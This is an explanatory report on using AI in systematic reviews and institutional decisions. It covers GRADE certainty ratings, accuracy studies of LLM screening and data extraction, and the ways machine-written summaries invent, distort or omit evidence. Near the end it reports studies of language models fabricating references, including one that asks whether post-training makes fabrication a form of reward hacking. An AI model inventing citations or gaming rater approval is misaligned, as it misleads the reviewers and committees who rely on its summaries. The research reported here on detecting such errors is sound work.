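# AI-assisted evidence synthesis and the limits of machine-written summaries in institutional decisions

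## What is evidence synthesis, and when is a conclusion an institution's judgment?

Evidence synthesis means gathering, appraising and combining the available evidence on a question by a stated method. Health ministries, guideline committees, insurers and regulators need it because nobody on their staff can read every study that bears on a decision, and anyone who reads only some of them may pick the ones that support a view they already hold. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024), in *Starting a review*, treat that bias as the main problem with ad hoc searching. They also argue on legal grounds that outsiders must be able to audit how reviewers reached their answer, because drug licensing and insurance coverage depend partly on such work.

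The strictest form is the systematic review, which follows a protocol that the reviewers fix in advance. Much of the method comes from Cochrane, a not-for-profit network of researchers, clinicians and patients that began in 1993, and Cochrane's reporting guidance covers each stage. The reviewers write down the question and the protocol, specifying the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes that matter. They search databases, trial registers and other sources for every study that might qualify, then screen what they find against the eligibility criteria. They extract data from each included study, such as the number of participants and the results, and assess its risk of bias, meaning the ways in which its design or conduct could have pushed the result in one direction. They combine the results by meta-analysis (a weighted statistical average) where the studies allow it and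 by another stated method where they don't, then rate how certain the combined evidence is. Finally, they write up the review, including the exact search terms and the reasons for leaving out studies that a reader might have expected to see.

At least two people do the screening, extraction and rating independently, and Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone. According to *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of the protocol, which is longer than many decision-makers can wait. Much of the interest in using software for some stages comes from this delay.

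An official who decides an asylum claim or a disability benefit works instead from one long case file about one person, with interview transcripts, medical letters, forms and earlier decisions. There is usually no protocol, and the official may learn what matters only by reading the file. Overlooking one small trial out of thirty may barely change a reviewer's average, but overlooking a single sentence in a medical letter can change the decision in a case. Still, both the official and the guideline committee have to reach a conclusion from material that somebody else has shortened.

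### Four products that people confuse

Four products can come between the raw evidence and its consequences. A summary is a shortened account of the evidence and contains no decision. A finding with a stated certainty is a claim about the world with a rating of how far to trust it. A recommendation is advice about what someone should do. A determination settles a matter and has consequences, such as a refusal, an approval or a funding rule.

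Summary and judgment are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same document, sometimes in the same paragraph. In an asylum file, "the applicant described two arrests" is summary. "The applicant gave inconsistent accounts of the arrests" comes close to a finding that the applicant is not credible, though it may look like summary. Specialists also blur the terms. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) uses "decisions" for both recommendations and decisions, though it separates the two when drawing conclusions. Under Cochrane's stricter approach, reviews should not recommend how to use a treatment in practice, because the right advice may depend on settings and circumstances that the reviewers cannot know.

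Suppose that six randomised trials tested a drug to prevent relapse in a chronic illness. They followed 2,400 patients for a year, half on the drug and half on placebo. In the placebo groups, 240 patients (20%) relapsed, compared with 180 (15%) in the drug groups.

The summary gives those figures and a few derived from them. The risk ratio is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.89 if the six trials are treated as one large trial. The absolute reduction is 5 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat 20 patients for a year to prevent one relapse.

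Even a pooled result involves a choice about which effect to pool. Relative effects tend to vary less between populations than absolute effects do, so *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) advises reviewers to pool the relative effect and then apply it to a typical starting risk. A risk ratio of 0.75 lowers a 20% risk to 15%, an 80% risk to 60%, and a 4% risk to 3%. "Cuts relapse by a quarter" is true of all three groups, but a reader who has only that phrase cannot tell whether five patients or a hundred must take the drug for one of them to benefit.

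### Rating the certainty

To turn the summary into a finding, someone has to judge how far to trust the 5 points. The common scheme for this is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which more than 100 organisations use, including the World Health Organization (WHO). Raters grade the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. If raters use a newer assessment tool, it starts at high but usually drops two levels for lack of randomisation.

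Raters then subtract a level for a serious problem, or two for a very serious one, on any of five grounds:

- risk of bias in the studies themselves
- inconsistency, where results differ widely and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question
- imprecision, from too few patients or too few events
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results never appeared

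They can also add levels, mostly to non-randomised evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

Certainty about an effect is separate from its size. In a review of compression stockings on long flights, whose results Schünemann and colleagues reprint, the stockings reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale. That is a big difference, but the certainty was low because the researchers had neither validated the measurement nor blinded it to who wore stockings. The certainty was high for the same review's results on symptomless blood clots.

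In the trials of the invented drug, a fifth of the patients dropped out before the year ended, and nobody knows how many of them relapsed. The raters therefore lower the certainty of the evidence by one level, to moderate. They don't lower it further for imprecision, because the confidence interval excludes a ratio of 1 (no effect) and the 420 relapses are just above a rule-of-thumb minimum of 400 events. Cochrane's guidance gives the example of writing "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low, so the finding reads "the drug probably reduces relapse from 20% to 15%."

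The word "probably" came from people weighing dropout, not from any trial, and other people might weigh it differently. GRADE "cannot be implemented mechanically", according to *What is GRADE?* from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference service, and two raters of the same evidence may reasonably disagree. Suppose the trial patients had an average age of 38, while half the people with the illness are over 65. One rater might leave the certainty rating unchanged, while another might lower it one level for indirectness, changing "probably" to "may". Guyatt (2025) explains in *Core GRADE 7* that GRADE users generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, so the second rater's doubt about age would all but rule out a strong recommendation before the committee met.

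### From evidence to advice

A committee needs more than the finding to make a recommendation. GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework is a form with a row for each criterion the committee should consider: whether the problem is a priority, how large the benefits and harms are, how certain the evidence is, how much the people affected value the outcomes, how the benefits and harms balance, what the option costs and whether it is worth the money, how it affects health equity, and whether it is acceptable and feasible. In the process that Moberg and colleagues describe, a technical team searches for the evidence and summarizes it in each row. A separate panel then makes the judgments and writes a justification.

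The invented committee learns that the drug makes 8 patients in every 100 gain a lot of weight, or one or two for each relapse prevented. A year's supply costs £2,000 per patient, or £40,000 per relapse prevented. Patients need monthly blood tests, which rural clinics will struggle to provide. *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, the manual of England's guideline body, NICE, also leaves such questions of feasibility to the committee's judgment, along with staff training and funding streams. The patients on the committee disagree about whether the trade-off is worthwhile. The committee makes a conditional recommendation that doctors offer the drug to patients who still want it once they know about the weight gain.

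The committee could not have learned from the six trials how much weight gain is worth accepting to avoid a relapse. Its recommendation also depends on values and a view of local circumstances, and two competent committees can differ on both.

Moberg and colleagues discuss women's groups that meet to work through problems around pregnancy and birth, an option with low-certainty evidence of benefit. Two WHO panels made different recommendations about these groups. The later panel recommended them conditionally, for rural areas with poor access to care, probably because researchers had run the trials there. The earlier panel had also seen that effects might differ in towns, but it declined to limit its advice to rural areas because people in towns can be marginalised and short of care too. Neither panel misread the trials, but they disagreed about how widely to apply the results and whom to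 risk leaving out.

### From advice to refusal

The recommendation goes to a public funder. The drug would cost £20 million a year for about 10,000 patients. It would prevent 500 relapses, each of which costs hospitals £8,000, so the funder would get £4 million back and the net cost would be £16 million. The funder has £12 million for all new treatments that year, so it refuses to pay for the drug.

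The refusal does not contradict anything that came before it. A richer funder could accept the same summary, the same "probably" and the same recommendation, and agree to pay for the drug. The refusal also depends on the funder's budget and other patients' claims on it, and it is binding, so a patient who wants the drug cannot get it at public expense.

It also drops the conditional recommendation, which lets a committee hedge. Moberg and colleagues point out that policy-makers cannot make "strong" or "conditional" decisions. They can adopt an option in full, adopt it while evaluating its effects, run a pilot, limit it to some places or groups, postpone, or decline. A reviewer can simply report that the certainty of the evidence is low or very low, but officials often have to choose anyway.

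### What makes a conclusion the institution's own

As a working definition, an institutional judgment is a conclusion that people with the proper authority reach through the required procedure, with reasons for which others can hold the institution to account. Its four marks are authority, procedure, reasons and answerability. If a consultant had written the funder's refusal word for word in a private memo a week earlier, the memo would not have counted as a refusal.

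Authority is a mandate to decide on behalf of others. Procedure includes declaring conflicts of interest, hearing the people entitled to a hearing, and considering the evidence that the rules require. Reasons are the easiest mark to leave out. The WHO guideline that limited women's groups to rural areas gave no justification, so Moberg and colleagues had to reconstruct what the panel had probably been thinking. Answerability means that somebody can demand those reasons and, in many systems, get the decision changed. Moberg and colleagues write that people who make policy decisions should be accountable to those affected by them.

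A board that follows its rules has made an institutional judgment even if its answer is wrong. A correct answer from someone with no mandate is not an institutional judgment. However, the definition doesn't specify how much consideration the board's members must give the question. A board could have the mandate, hold the meeting, sign reasons that someone else drafted and sit through the appeal without any member having weighed anything. It would formally have all four marks, but whether its conclusion counts as a judgment depends on how much actual consideration the procedure requires.

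Institutional decision-makers relied on summaries written by others long before AI. Ministers decide from briefs that civil servants write, many judges use memos from clerks, and the panel in the evidence-to-decision framework works mainly from the technical team's summaries. Courts have had to rule on how far an official may depend on such help. The complaint that the decision-maker never read the originals is therefore not, by itself, an argument against using software. The question is what changes when the summary comes from a large language model (LLM), software trained on text that produces new text in reply to a prompt.

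A panel member can ask an analyst why she left out a trial, and the analyst has a reputation to lose. An LLM can also produce a written answer to that question, but it has no job or professional standing at stake, and one model may repeat the same fault in thousands of summaries. But software does not get tired after reading hundreds of abstracts.

Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence syntheses still hold human authors accountable for the whole synthesis when AI is used. Their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) also requires authors to declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". Its examples include choosing studies, extracting data, rating certainty and even drafting a plain-language summary. On that view, hardly any stage is purely clerical, so it is hard to give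 the summarising to software and keep the judging for people.

Accountable authors and officials can correct the software only if they notice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong output, and omission errors, in which they fail to act on something the output did not mention. The committee would make a commission error if it recommended the drug because a summary of the six trials wrongly gave the relapse rate on the drug as 5%. It would make an omission error if the summary left out the weight gain and nobody on the committee thought to ask about side effects.

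## How does an AI-assisted evidence review work, and how accurate is it?

An AI-assisted review follows the stages of an ordinary systematic review, with software doing part of the work at each stage. Workflows differ most in what people do with the output. They may verify it by checking the model's answer against the source. They may work in parallel, doing the same task without seeing the model's answer so that someone can compare the two. Or they may only adjudicate, settling cases where two answers differ.

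### What the software does at each stage

For the search, the model receives the review question and returns search terms or a complete query for a database such as PubMed. A person, ideally a librarian, corrects the query before running it. The database has to supply the records because a language model can't reliably list studies from memory. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, cite an experiment in which researchers asked three early chatbots to reproduce the reference lists of 11 published reviews. None recalled more than 13.7% of the references, and 29% of those GPT-4 returned did not exist. Newer tools search live databases, but the responsible AI guidance that Cochrane recommends to its authors accepts them only for exploring a topic early on, not for the formal search.

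The next step is to screen titles and abstracts. The model receives one record at a time with the eligibility criteria and returns "include" or "exclude", often with a reason. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* describes older software that only sorts the records so that people read those most likely to be eligible first. A person may screen every record in parallel with the model or look only at the records the model included.

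The wording of the instructions matters a good deal in screening. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on the records of a real review. It scored screening by F2, calculated as 5PS ÷ (4P + S), which combines sensitivity (S) with precision (P), the share of kept records that are eligible, and gives sensitivity more weight. Asking whether an abstract met the inclusion criteria, instead of asking a generic question, raised the score by 17%. Asking the model to reason about exclusion as well raised it by 29%.

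In full-text screening, the model receives the whole paper and decides whether to include it, giving a reason for any exclusion. In Zabaleta and Lin's tests, small models and models that can take in little text at once gave a usable yes or no in as few as 40% of cases. Teams can set the software to keep doubtful papers. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a two-year programme that did this deliberately. The programme's AI kept at least 99% of the eligible papers but rejected only 6–22% of the ineligible ones, so people still had to read and reject the rest.

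For data extraction, the model receives the paper and a form, and returns a value for each field, such as the number of patients in each group. Ideally each value has a source link, a pointer to the supporting passage, so that a person can verify it quickly. For risk of bias, the form contains questions of judgment, such as whether the staff enrolling patients could have guessed which treatment came next. The model returns a rating and a justification for each type of bias. A person checking the ratings can't look up the right answers and has to make the judgments again.

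Pooling is the step that least needs a language model, because ordinary statistical code calculates the weighted average. The hard part is giving that code the right numbers. *The science behind your doctor’s advice can take years*, from the Austrian university IT:U, describes AutoForest, a tool that takes the studies scientists upload, works out what they compare, extracts the numbers, runs the statistics and draws a forest plot, the standard chart of trial results. If a tool like this swapped the drug and placebo groups in the invented relapse trials, the risk ratio of 0.75 would become 1.33, and a drug that prevents relapse would appear to cause it. So a person should check that each number went in the right place, even if nobody needs to check the arithmetic.

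In the last step, the model turns the tables and pooled results into a narrative summary, which people have to check for distortion as well as for wrong numbers.

Some systems now run nearly all of this in sequence. In PARIS, which Cruz and colleagues built, one AI agent directs 15 others through the review, from framing the question to drafting a manuscript. (An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools.) The system stops three times for a researcher to rule on borderline papers, judge whether the collection of studies is adequate, and decide on the outline. When Cruz and colleagues audited two complete runs, they found incomplete searches, counts that changed from one agent to the next, and checkpoint decisions that people were meant to make but had delegated or left unrecorded. So far, only one of the system's own agents has judged the quality of its reviews.

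### Ten thousand records

Researchers have measured screening more than any other stage. Some of the best published figures are for otto-SR, a workflow that a team led by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto built from large language models. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that otto-SR screened with 96.7% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for human researchers who did the same screening.

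If a search returns 10,000 records and 200 of them are eligible, sensitivity is measured on those 200 and specificity on the other 9,800.

| | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept (of 200) | 193 | 163 |
| Eligible studies missed | 7 | 37 |
| Ineligible records wrongly kept (of 9,800) | 206 | 186 |
| Share of kept records that are eligible | 48% | 47% |

Overall accuracy would not show this difference. If 200 of 10,000 records were relevant, software that rejected every record would be 98% accurate but would find none of the relevant ones.

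On these figures, otto-SR misses 30 fewer studies than the humans do and wrongly keeps 20 more records. That is a very good trade, because a wrongly kept record is easier to catch than a missed study. Someone who opens the paper can see that the patients were children or that there was no control group, and exclude it. Checking all 206 at ten minutes each would take about 34 hours. If nobody checks them, an ineligible trial can end up in the average. A missed study sits among some 9,600 rejected records that nobody plans to look at again. A random 500 of those would contain, on average, about a third of one missed study, so a reviewer who re-read them would probably find none and conclude that the screening had gone well.

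A missed study can also change the answer. Suppose one of the six invented relapse trials had 400 patients and showed no effect, with 40 relapses in each group of 200. If the screening misses that trial, the relapse rate on the drug falls from 15% to 14%, and the apparent benefit grows from 5 points to 6. The total number of relapses drops from 420 to 340, below the rule-of-thumb minimum of 400, so the raters may well lower the certainty by another level. In that case, the committee would read that the drug "may" reduce relapse from 20% to 14%. Both the 14% and the "may" would be wrong, and the committee could not tell from the review that a missing trial was the cause.

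The same two percentages can also lead to very different workloads. If only 20 of the 10,000 records were eligible, otto-SR would keep 19 of them at the same rates, along with 210 ineligible ones, and precision would fall from 48% to 8%. The share of eligible records varies this much in real reviews. Of the five in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, one had 70 eligible studies among 485 records (14%) and another had 20 among 3,966 (0.5%).

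*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* reports precision of up to 93% on a balanced set of 800 records. When the best combinations of model and prompt screened all 119,695 records from repeated searches for 23 Cochrane reviews, precision fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%. At the low end, someone has to read 250 of the records the models selected to find one that is eligible. Sensitivity ranged from 76% to 100%, so a review team could not have known beforehand whether it would lose none of its eligible studies or nearly a quarter of them.

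Claims of perfect sensitivity can rest on very few eligible papers. Zabaleta and Lin combined the votes of several models into a screen that missed no eligible papers in their evaluation set, at a precision of 27.5%, while cutting the reading by about 90%. But that set was only part of a hand-labelled sample of 2,000 records, which contained just 52 eligible papers. They then ran the screen on the other 40,981 records, re-read 500 of the 36,816 it rejected, and found two eligible papers. At that rate the screen missed about 147 papers, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 530. It had found 1,767 eligible papers in the same batch, so its real sensitivity was probably closer to 92%, which is still better than many human screeners manage.

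All these figures also cover only the studies that the search found. If the search finds 200 eligible studies and misses another 20, a workflow that keeps 193 of the 200 during screening has found 88% of all eligible studies, not 96.5%.

### The otto-SR study

Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR in four phases. In the first, the software and graduate-level researchers screened 32,357 records from five reviews. The table above is based on the results. In the second, both extracted data from 495 studies in seven reviews. Otto-SR extracted 93.1% of the 4,495 data points correctly, and the researchers 79.7%.

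The third phase tested the software's risk-of-bias ratings on 345 studies from 12 reviews, without human competitors. The team used Gwet's AC2 to measure how closely these ratings agreed with a reference set. AC2 corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree. The software scored 0.98 on the usual tool for randomised trials and 0.95 on a tool for non-randomised studies, but 0.74 on the one for studies of diagnostic tests. AC2 tends to be high when most ratings fall into one category, so the 0.98 is hard to compare with other results. In an earlier evaluation that Cruz and colleagues cite, language models matched expert judgments on 84.5–89.5% of questions about 30 trials.

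In the fourth phase, otto-SR reproduced and updated the main analysis of all 12 reviews in one Cochrane issue, starting from 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25), which implies that about nine reviews lost none and about three lost at least one. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra 50 may be newer than the original searches.

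The new meta-analyses made the result statistically significant in two reviews where it had not been before, and removed significance in one. The main conclusion could therefore change in a quarter of the reviews. However, a small change can move an estimate across the significance threshold if it was already close, and adding studies usually narrows the confidence interval, so a guideline committee would want to know how much the estimated effects changed.

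In this last phase, two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the new averages used data that they had verified. The result is therefore good evidence for otto-SR plus two careful reviewers, but weaker evidence for otto-SR alone. Reviewing discrepancies also can't catch an error that the software and the original authors both made, because their answers match. In an abstract of the same title for a health-economics conference in May 2026, Cao called the performance "superhuman" and wrote that the software had done in two days what would take about 12 work-years by hand, but didn't mention the two reviewers.

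Justin Clark of Bond University was excited by the study at first, but became less enthusiastic after reading it closely. "It only does two of the big tasks of a review", he told *Nature*, in a report excerpted in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025). Otto-SR did not design the review, run the search, assess risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The team has since added risk-of-bias assessment, but the rest of the criticism holds. The missing tasks also weaken the comparison with 12 work-years, which presumably include them.

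### Extraction with a person checking

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested a more modest arrangement within six ongoing reviews. In one arm, Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracted the data and a human verified them. In the other arm, people did all the work. Adjudicators then judged 9,341 data elements from 63 studies without knowing which arm each answer came from.

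In the AI-assisted arm, 91.0% of the elements were correct, compared with 89.0% in the human-only arm. Major errors made up 2.5% and 2.7%, respectively. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or roughly 43 hours over the 63 studies if the median was typical, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently.

The 2-point difference in accuracy is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. The intervals (90.4% to 91.6%, and 88.3% to 89.6%) do not overlap, but their width is what one would get by treating the 9,341 elements as independent. The elements came from only 63 papers, and one badly written paper can cause a dozen errors, so the real uncertainty is greater. For major errors, even the published intervals overlap. The safest reading is that the AI-assisted method was about as accurate as the human one and considerably faster.

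Missed items were the most common error in both arms. Values recorded in the AI-assisted arm were correct 99.2% of the time, but the arm captured only 89.4% of what it should have found. The human-only arm did slightly worse on both measures, at 98.9% and 86.5%. A reviewer who checks each value on the form against the paper will catch wrong numbers but not results missing from the form. To find those, she has to read the paper for what else it might contain, which uses up some of the 41 minutes saved.

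The two arms gave the same answer for 77.2% of the elements and different answers for the other 22.8%. Their error rates were 9.0% and 11.0%, so errors can explain differences on at most 20.0% of the elements. The adjudicators must therefore have accepted both answers in at least some of the cases where the arms differed. Many fields have no single right entry, which is probably why Gartlehner and colleagues list subjective judgment among the study's limitations.

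### Easy fields and hard ones

An average accuracy over thousands of data elements combines publication years with questions that experts argue about. Zabaleta and Lin reported results for these separately. Model accuracy reached 97% for the year of publication. For a paper's computational approach, which could fall into several categories from a list, they used the Jaccard index, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If a person lists calibration, sensitivity analysis and validation, and the model lists only calibration and validation, the index is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The models reached 0.37 on computational approach. The strongest model recovered only 30% of the evidence that people had recorded about how well each method worked, and 25% of the limitations.

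Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, found a similar range of accuracy with proprietary models. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 the full text of 536 papers that simulate the spread of COVID-19, and had them fill in a form that human reviewers had already completed for each paper. Average accuracy per paper was 78% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-5.0. Accuracy on individual fields of the form ranged from 32% to 100%, and was lowest for complex or subjective fields. The human extraction had taken about a year, while each model's run cost less than $10.

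The fields that are hard to extract are often the ones that matter to a committee weighing a treatment. Raters use a paper's limitations to judge the certainty of its evidence, so a model that recovered only a quarter of them would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 25% figure may not apply to medicine, because SciLitBench comes from a review of computing methods, not drug trials. In the two-year programme on literature reviews, the AI's extracted values were 98–100% accurate but only 85–98% complete. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings.

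Random gaps only add noise, but missing null results push the average towards showing an effect. Publication bias causes the same distortion, but here it could arise within the review itself.

### What the scores are measured against

Every figure so far depends on a reference standard, a set of human-made answers that the researchers treated as correct. In the first phase of the otto-SR study, the standard was the original reviewers' final decisions. If the software kept an eligible study that the reviewers had overlooked, this was counted as an error. The fourth phase's count of 114 studies against 64 suggests that this may have happened fairly often. If the software and the reviewers both overlooked an eligible study, it was not counted as a miss.

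The standard also puts the human reviewers at a disadvantage. People who screen by another team's criteria may read a borderline criterion differently from the team that wrote it, and the scoring counts each such difference as an error. The 81.7% figure therefore reflects both the eligible studies these researchers missed and their disagreements with the original team. Cao and colleagues used a better standard for extraction and risk of bias, because blinded adjudicators reviewed the original answers first.

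Human accuracy in data extraction varies a lot between studies. People got 79.7% right in the otto-SR study and 89.0% in that of Gartlehner and colleagues. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research that found errors in about 15% of extracted items, most of them minor. Otto-SR's 13-point lead over the humans in its own study would shrink to 4 points against those in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. The fields were different, so the comparison is rough, but the size of AI's lead seems to depend at least as much on the humans as on the AI.

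Human reviewers can also be unreliable. In Cinar and colleagues' study, two trained reviewers independently filled in the form for every paper, and they agreed on average 74% of the time before a third person settled the differences. When two people disagree about a field that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement on 26% of the fields therefore means that the reviewers' average error rate was at least 13%. Their average accuracy was at most 87%, not far above GPT-5.0's 82%. Cinar and colleagues suggest using a second model as a check. If the two models disagree, one may have made something up, and if they agree with each other but not with the human answer, the human answer may be wrong. The second inference is riskier because both models can misread a paper in the same way.

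Otto-SR's developers ran the otto-SR study. Developers know how to word the prompts and which settings work, but an ordinary review team may not. As of 2026 the developers had not released the software to the public, so the librarian who compiled UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* could not assess it. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that the literature generally reports good performance but rarely describes safeguards that a reader could verify.

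These studies used old models, which probably biases their results against AI. Gartlehner and colleagues used three versions of Claude, from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet. According to the UBC page, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction. Even studies from 2026 tend to use models several generations behind those now available to review teams, and the tests of newer models are small. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had two more recent models extract 48 fields from each of eight knee-surgery studies. That makes 384 fields, about 4% of the number Gartlehner and colleagues had.

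Current models very likely do better than the published figures, but it is unclear by how much. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.0 improved Cinar and colleagues' results by less than 4 points, and some of the remaining gap comes from ambiguous questions and mistaken human answers, which no model can fix. Better models should help most with mundane failures, such as losing track of the content of a long paper or misreading a table.

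### Cochrane's platform study

A review team would want an independent test of tools it can buy, done in real reviews, with results recent enough to be useful. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who do or use reviews, 89% of whom had used an automation tool. The biggest barrier was that people did not know how well a given tool performed.

Cochrane set out to provide such a test in 2026 with CESAR, described in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026). Its design comes from adaptive platform trials, which became well known during the pandemic. These trials test several treatments against one shared control group, and researchers can drop a failing treatment or add a new one without starting again. CESAR compares AI tools with Cochrane's usual two-person process on abstract screening, full-text screening and data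 extraction, both with a person checking the tool and with the tool working alone.

An open call drew 48 proposals, of which 18 passed the initial screening. Staff scored these, and members of an AI methods group ranked the best of them. Cochrane judged the proposals on what the developers submitted, required published validation studies, and excluded tools that carry out several tasks in a row without human oversight. It selected two commercial products, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Cochrane had hoped to favour open-source software but received few mature candidates, and the only open-source tool to reach the final seven could not extract data. Otto-SR made the shortlist of nine but was not selected.

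*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides by Gartlehner, gives stopping rules for screening and extraction tools. A screening tool is eliminated if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For extraction, the same two limits are 90% and 98%, and the measured share of major errors may not exceed 3%. Most of the limits come from a survey of what users expect, with the lower limit in each pair set at a level that three quarters of users would expect a tool to exceed.

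If sensitivity means the same thing in both studies, both arms of the 2025 extraction study would fall short of the 90% threshold. The AI-assisted arm captured 89.4% of the data and the human-only arm 86.5%. Users apparently expect more from software than trained people deliver. That may be sensible for a tool that hundreds of reviews might use, but a tool could miss the threshold and still do better than the process it would replace.

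The CESAR team will also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the results stay the same, a check that most other studies skip. Cinar and colleagues ran each model only once per paper and list this as a limitation. The CESAR team will then trace how errors affect the meta-analyses and the ratings of certainty, which is closer to what a committee needs to know than the percentage of correct fields.

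Gartlehner, who leads the project, has a declared conflict of interest because he also works at RTI International, a research institute that bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal relationship with either company and doesn't use their tools in his own reviews.

Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026, and in September it still expected findings before the end of the year (Cochrane, 2026). The project was due to finish on 30 November, according to Gartlehner's employer, the University for Continuing Education Krems, but no results had appeared by early December.

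When the results appear, they may be less decisive than the design suggests. The study plans to use 10 to 15 updates of existing reviews, chosen for convenience, and its analysis is exploratory. The 12 Cochrane reviews that otto-SR reproduced had 64 eligible studies in total, or about five each. If 15 updates also yield about five each, there will be 75 eligible studies. A tool that found 71 of them would have a sensitivity of 95%, with a confidence interval from about 87% to 98%, and the interval would be wider if the two tools split the reviews between them. In the example of 10,000 records, a sensitivity of 87% would mean 26 missed studies, and 98% would mean 4.

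## What do machine-written summaries invent, distort or leave out?

Machine-written summaries go wrong in at least seven ways. The table gives an example of each from an imagined summary of the six relapse trials.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented source | The summary cites a seventh trial that nobody ran. |
| Real source, unsupported claim | It cites one of the six trials for a fall in hospital admissions, which that trial did not measure. |
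| Conclusion too broad | "The drug prevents relapse", with no mention that the trials lasted one year. |
| Lost uncertainty | "Reduces relapse" replaces "probably reduces relapse". |
| Unstable output | A second run on the same trials leaves out the dropouts that the first run mentioned. |
| Changed emphasis | Four sentences describe the benefit, and half of the last one mentions the weight gain. |
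| Omitted fact | The weight gain is missing. |

### Invented sources

A model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes everything else, by choosing likely words one after another. Those words are usually right for a famous paper, but for an obscure one the model may combine a real researcher, a real journal and a plausible title into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web access to supply the missing reference in 69 biomedical passages. In 55.4% of the responses, the reference's title matched no paper in four large indexes. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in only 31.8%. Their figures are more useful than the overall average, which includes some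 very small models and some from 2023. Across all 26 models, a reference to a real paper usually had the right journal and year, but the author list was wrong about half the time, typically because it gave the real first author and then invented co-authors.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references, compared with 13.0% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. The test may be harder than everyday use. In 50 of the 69 passages, Topaz and colleagues removed a fabricated reference that had appeared in a published paper, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

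Asking a model for references seems to lead it to invent some. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercial models without search. When prompts asked for references, the models invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of those they gave. When prompts did not ask, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more after post-training than before it. One possible explanation is that raters counted references without checking them, and so rewarded invented ones as much as real ones. Naboulsi does not consider this proven, because a model that simply follows instructions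 might behave the same way.

Newer models may invent more references when they have no internet access. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that models released in 2026 by three Chinese developers gave far more references than their 2025 predecessors, so each answer contained more fake ones, even where the share of fakes had not risen. The suggested cause is training with search tools, which may lead a model to cite sources even when it cannot search.

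With search switched on, invention is much rarer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped models and agents. Depending on the system, 3–13% led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, averaged 10.7%, against 4.8% for ordinary search. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent but only 3.5% for OpenAI's, so long research reports do not have to contain more fake links.

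Most of those systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the rate has probably fallen since. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), 98.5% of the pages GPT-5 cited came from its own search results, up from 92.7% for GPT-4o. If those results were real pages, GPT-5 invented at most 1.5% of its citations.

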